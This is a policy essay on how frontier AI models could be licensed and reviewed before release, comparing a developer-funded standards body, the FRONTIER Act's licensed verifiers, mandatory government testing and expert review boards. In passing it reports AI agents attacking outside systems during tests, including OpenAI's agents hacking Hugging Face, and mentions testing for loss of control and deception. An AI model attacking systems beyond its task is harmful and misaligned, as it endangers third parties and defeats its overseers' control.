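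A licence to release a model would depend on meeting safety standards. A licence could also be required to develop one, because a thief could steal a model before release, and its developer could use it internally without releasing it. A development licence might require good security and a risk assessment before training begins. There are precedents for controls at this stage. Experimental aircraft need special certification before test flights, and most US laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. The 2026 incidents in which agents attacked outside systems during tests strengthen the case for licensing development, because a licence that applied only to public release would not have prevented them.

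Licensing would also let a body that answers to the public decide how much risk is acceptable. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported FDA-style approval for certain AI systems, and a later one in which 70% did. The polls are old and are weak evidence of how much delay people would accept, but a developer has no better claim than a public body to decide what risk everyone else should bear.

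### Objections and replies

Licensing could delay useful models and fix today's poor tests in law. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the danger of acting too early and warn that excessive rules could even hold back AI safety research. They recommend investing in better tests first and updating the requirements regularly. Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026) summarizes a proposal for expert boards to classify AI risks through precedent, so the categories could change with the technology. That would be more flexible than a fixed list, but developers might find early decisions hard to predict.

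Experience with drug approval suggests that money reduces delays better than deadlines do. Forrest and colleagues describe one study in which approvals came 3.3 months faster for every 100 staff the FDA added. In another, drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to later need serious safety warnings or leave the market. Neither study was an experiment, but a rule that automatically approved a model after 30 days would risk hasty decisions.

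Another objection is that the companies could capture their regulator. Officials who know less than the developers may come to rely on them, or may hope to work for them later. Anderljung and colleagues recommend hiring more experts, consulting a wide range of groups and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. Research on the FDA does not settle whether the worry is justified. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies of what influences the agency's approvals beyond clinical evidence, and more than half came from two research programmes. Informal influence is also hard to measure.

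Politicians could also capture a licensing authority. Sexton warns that future administrations could use control over releases for purposes other than safety, but he argues that the White House already has a veto in practice, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. A statute that required published reasons and allowed a prompt appeal would carry less of this danger than such an order, but more than a system in which officials had no power over releases.

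Licensing may favour large firms because much of its cost is fixed. A $2 million review would cost a company with annual revenue of $500 million 0.4% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $10 million 20%. Large companies could therefore benefit from rules they publicly complain about. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which is a reason to examine its proposals carefully, but not to dismiss them.

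The paper accepts that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggests subsidies for smaller ones. Requiring licences only for the most capable models would also exempt most start-ups. The evidence from drug regulation is again mixed. One early study found that larger firms got faster approvals, while later work found that a firm's characteristics had little effect, or that they mattered less after the FDA began charging for reviews.

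Foreign and open models are the hardest problem for licensing. A national authority can stop a foreign company from selling a model in its market, and can bar its own developers from publishing dangerous weights. But it cannot easily stop people from downloading weights published abroad, as millions did with DeepSeek-R1. Strict rules could also encourage developers to move abroad.

Anderljung and colleagues argue that a model's abilities should count as dangerous only if access to them significantly increases the risk beyond that posed by what people can already do. If an equally capable foreign model is free to download, blocking a domestic one may achieve little. But if the domestic model is well ahead, delaying its release could give software companies time to fix flaws, or laboratories time to improve their defences, before a comparable model appears elsewhere. The case for a national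 licence is therefore strongest for the few models that are far ahead of anything freely available, and it weakens as others catch up.

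## How could expert review be built into regulation?

Most proposals to give expert review legal force follow one of four designs. In all four, outsiders assess the model or its developer, but the designs differ in who can stop a release.

| Design | Who reviews | Who pays | What triggers a review | Who can block a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded standards body | The body's own testers | Developers | A planned release | Nobody at first; later perhaps the body | A few large firms could control it |
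| Licensed private verifiers | A licensed verifier that the developer chooses | The developer | The calendar, with a report at least every six months; extra reports after major changes | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Nobody has to judge a model before its launch |
| Mandatory testing | A government agency or authorized private testers | Taxpayers, developers or both | Training computation above a threshold | The government | Officials could misuse the power or run out of time |
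| Review boards | A standing board of experts | Probably the applicant | A system that needs a risk category | The board or a regulator, depending on the law | Early decisions may not fit later models |

### A standards body that developers fund

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Developers would fund the body, which would vet models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US securities brokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

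The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* sets out a plan in which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and a review body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the US once the process had been shown to work. The longest reviews would take about 21 working days, roughly matching the 20 business days in the EU's code, but many could be shorter because 30 days is a maximum.

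Requiring developers to take part in review is also weaker than requiring their models to pass it. FINRA can expel a broker, who then cannot lawfully deal with the public. Unless the AI body had a similar power, a developer might meet the requirement just by submitting its model, whatever the testers found.

The idea quickly gained support. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. By mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Two weeks later, all three companies signed an accord at the White House that left each company to hire its own auditor and did not create a standards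 body.

The main objection to the plan is that the largest firms would control their own regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it to credit rating, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. That arrangement damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid industry control by giving public members a majority on its board, but some of them may develop conflicts of interest over time, which could shift the board's priorities.

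The danger is greater in AI because there are few developers. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so hardly any could harm it by leaving, but a voluntary AI body could lose much of its budget if one or two developers left. The largest developers could also write standards that suited their own methods and burdened newcomers. Rivalry between them would provide some protection. Elon Musk has suggested that competing companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Competitors would have a strong motive to find faults, though also a motive to exaggerate them.

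The Council advises separating three functions from the start. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Evaluation would be the third function. This separation would address much of the concern about industry influence, because companies would no longer fund the standards that governed them. They might still have some influence, since whoever builds the tools affects what testers can measure.

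No funding arrangement would solve the problem of secrecy. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and some of its findings would be useful to an attacker. If intelligence agencies took charge of those findings, the public and foreign governments would have less reason to trust the body. If the body avoided investigating dangerous abilities, the US might first learn of one from an adversary.

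### Private verifiers with a government licence

The second design began with a draft law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, released on 4 June 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), and that each large developer would have had to hire one to check whether its safety framework was adequate and whether it followed that framework. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the audits would have taken place twice a year.

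The draft's limits on state law, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, drew the most opposition. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page text within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). King recounts in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states also signed a letter against the limits on state law.

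Obernolte and Trahan then wrote a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July. It would give the job of licensing IVOs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places their developers in three tiers:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
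|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework and have an outsider audit compliance with it every year |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The IVO would have a much harder job than the compliance auditor. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A private firm would therefore make a value judgement that drug law leaves to a public agency. Kalkar and colleagues argue that IVOs should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulatory intervention. The Under Secretary could limit their discretion, because applicants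 for a licence must submit their methods for approval. But if two approved IVOs valued benefits differently, a developer could choose the one that valued them more highly.

The bill would give IVOs better access than most outside reviewers have now. IVOs could see unredacted records and speak to staff, and they would have to describe any limits on their access in their reports. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

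King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition to reward good verifiers, since no developer wants one known for being slow or incompetent. That is plausible, but developers may also avoid a verifier known for being strict. The bill partly addresses this problem, since an IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a suitable correction. It would therefore have a good reason to put its doubts in writing. Lawsuits would be a weaker deterrent, because victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct.

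The bill's largest gap concerns the decision to release a model. Sexton objects that neither this bill nor the earlier draft requires anyone to decide before a launch whether to block it. A developer that released a model every two months could launch three between reports. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a major change, but would not have to.

The bill does include an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. If an order like the one against Anthropic in June rested on such a risk, the government would then have to publish its reasons and hold a hearing, although an administration could try to avoid this by citing a different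 ground.

King supports the bill but points out two loopholes. A company could spend far more than $10 billion on AI and still escape the top tier because it had little revenue. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the law might not cover a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of its targets. Some developers would face fewer checks as a result. For example, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would need an audit under Illinois's law but not under the federal bill.

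Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the earlier draft had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI backed the bill in September. That month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. In November, Kalkar and colleagues still listed both texts as proposals. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

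Even if the bill passed quickly, reviews would not follow quickly. Suppose it became law on 1 February 2027. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If that licence were issued on the day the rules were due, a developer could wait until the end of July 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first regular report might not arrive until early 2029.

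### Mandatory testing with a power to block

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a stronger power. He writes that Anthropic used to favour transparency laws because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and early rules could have missed the worst of them. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability persuaded him that it was time for binding rules modelled on aviation regulation.

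Under a legislative proposal that Anthropic published with the essay, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model if it decided, in light of those tests, that the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also wants officials to be able to reverse a release. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this would let the government act without first finding that a catastrophe was imminent.

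The proposal leaves open whether a government agency or authorized private firms would do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government tester could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier laboratories and a private testing industry would have to start from scratch. Sexton adds that CAISI could use classified information more easily than a private firm. But the government would then control both testing and enforcement, and the White House could interfere with both.

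Amodei would restrict the blocking power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Sexton would make each decision to block temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. He would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to a model before the public. These limits would help, but an official looking for a pretext to block a model could probably find one in automated research, because almost any improvement in a model's coding might speed up research.

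The law would also have to specify what happens if the testers run out of time, which could matter as much as whether they can block a release. The Institute analyses a framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer can go ahead once a deadline passes. If 36 models arrived in a year and CAISI finished 24 reviews on time, the other 12 could be released without a completed review. Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could delay every model, including harmless ones.

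Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also proposes mandatory government tests before release for the models that define the frontier, alongside developers' own tests and assessments by qualified outsiders. It calls for a discussion about whether to prohibit the most dangerous AI capabilities.

A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. It cites as precedents the US categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels for laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and a company that hid known risks would face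 penalties.

This would end letting developers write their own thresholds, which is a clear improvement on the FRONTIER Act's reliance on each company's framework. But it is harder to assign a hazard level to a model than to a pathogen, because a model's danger depends on its tools and filters. Six months is also a short time to turn an immature science into fixed categories. Penalties for hiding risks would do little about a company that disclosed everything but disagreed with its examiners.

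### Review boards

The fourth design lets the categories develop case by case. Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas propose it in a paper summarized by Legal Theory Blog. They would keep the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act, but expert boards would assign systems to tiers and treat earlier decisions as precedents. They draw on drug approval and institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people.

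In the US, a research board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It decides by majority vote and can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. The institution's managers cannot overrule a refusal.

But under the same rules, boards are supposed to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so they would have to ignore the chance that someone might later use a model to make a weapon. Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas address a version of this problem by proposing to extend the Belmont Report's principles of respect, beneficence and justice to everyone an AI system affects, including people who never use it. The report, the 1979 statement of principles behind US research ethics, was written to protect the people who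 take part in a study. Extending it is essential for frontier models, because the people they are most likely to harm are outside the study.

They argue that review boards have coped well with technologies nobody foresaw, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but boards can be evaded. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and Chinese investigators later found that he had forged his ethics approval. This happened outside the US system, but any board depends on honest applications. Researchers can also look for a lenient board. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office invented a medical study and got one commercial board to approve it after two others had refused.

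Precedents could help developers predict how a board will treat a model, but only if the board publishes its reasons. If the reasons describe how a model could help make a pathogen, the board will have to keep part of them secret. A precedent may also go out of date within months. For example, a board might be right to accept a certain score on a biology test for a model that only answers questions, but wrong to accept the same score for one that can also run laboratory equipment.

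### A three-to-two split, ten days before launch

Suppose five reviewers examine a new model that its developer plans to launch in ten days. Three conclude that it would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The other two think its instructions would fail in a real laboratory.

The vote alone is weak evidence. If every reviewer has the same accuracy, *a*, and they make independent errors, each vote for danger multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by *a*/(1 − *a*), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Two votes on each side cancel out:

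new odds = old odds × *a*/(1 − *a*)

The panel's verdict therefore carries as much weight as one reviewer's opinion. If each reviewer is right 77% of the time, a verdict that the model is dangerous multiplies the odds that it is by about 3.3. A 2% chance of danger before the review becomes about 6%, and a 30% chance becomes 59%. At 6%, blocking the launch minimizes expected harm if releasing a dangerous model would do more than about 15 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. The decision-maker should also find out how each reviewer voted, since a virologist's view of a laboratory protocol deserves more weight than a security engineer's.

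| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | What the developer can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body, voluntary stage | The developer | The reviewers' findings and its own tests | Launch on time, delay or add safeguards |
| Standards body, compulsory stage | Probably the body, under rules nobody has written yet | The body's tests | If refused, fix the model and resubmit it, or appeal if the rules allow |
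| FRONTIER Act | The IVO decides whether to alert the Commerce Secretary, who decides whether to intervene | The IVO's findings, company records and any technical assessment by the government | Launch unless an order arrives; contest an order at a hearing and later in court |
| Mandatory testing | The government | Third-party tests of the biological risk | If blocked, add safeguards and ask for another test, or challenge the decision |
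| Review board | The board if its votes are binding, otherwise a regulator | The application, the reviewers' reasons and earlier decisions | Respond to the reasons, change the model or accept stricter duties |

Under Hassabis's plan for a standards body, the developer would receive a warning 20 days into a 30-day review. While review was voluntary, the developer could still launch on time, as it can today. Once review became compulsory, the result would depend on whether the rules required a developer to pass the review or only to complete it.

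The FRONTIER Act has no voting rule for the people who work for an IVO. The IVO's lead official signs the report and could side with the minority, but must also certify that the report omits nothing material, which would probably mean disclosing the disagreement. The bill's separate expert panels would not resolve the disagreement, because they advise only on verifiers' licences.

If the IVO decided that the weakness posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, leaving about a week before launch. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order of up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. A final order would last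 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could not go to court until the final order, except with constitutional claims. The penalty for ignoring either order would be up to $10 million a day.

If the IVO found the safeguards inadequate but saw no imminent risk, the bill itself would not prevent the developer from launching. Even if the IVO delivered a regular report on the day of the vote, the developer's written response would not be due until 14 days later, four days after the launch. Regulations under the bill could require a quicker correction.

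**Mandatory testing.** Under Anthropic's proposal, if reviewers disagreed, officials would decide whether the assessment showed an unacceptable risk, and they would not have to follow the majority. If they were still undecided on launch day, the model would be released under a law that set a deadline for the testers, but held back under a law that required approval. Officials would have a narrower question to decide under the November framework, because they could place the model in the higher hazard level and require the matching safeguards while they investigated.

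A **review board** could have the power to block a model's release or only to advise the regulator, and there are precedents for both. On a research ethics board, a three-to-two vote would be enough to refuse approval. On an FDA advisory committee, the same vote would be advice, and the agency is more likely to depart from that advice when the committee is divided. If the board only assigned the model to a tier, as Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas propose for the EU, the vote might bring stricter duties without preventing the launch.

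The reviewers disagree about whether the instructions would work, which is a factual question that further tests could help settle. Skilled biologists could try the disputed steps with a harmless organism, but ten days is probably too short for that. To gain time, the developer could release the model with its biology answers blocked and keep the weights private until the trial was over. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary order this, because a restriction can apply to particular uses or users. The filters would have to withstand attack, and the five reviewers could spend the ten days testing them.
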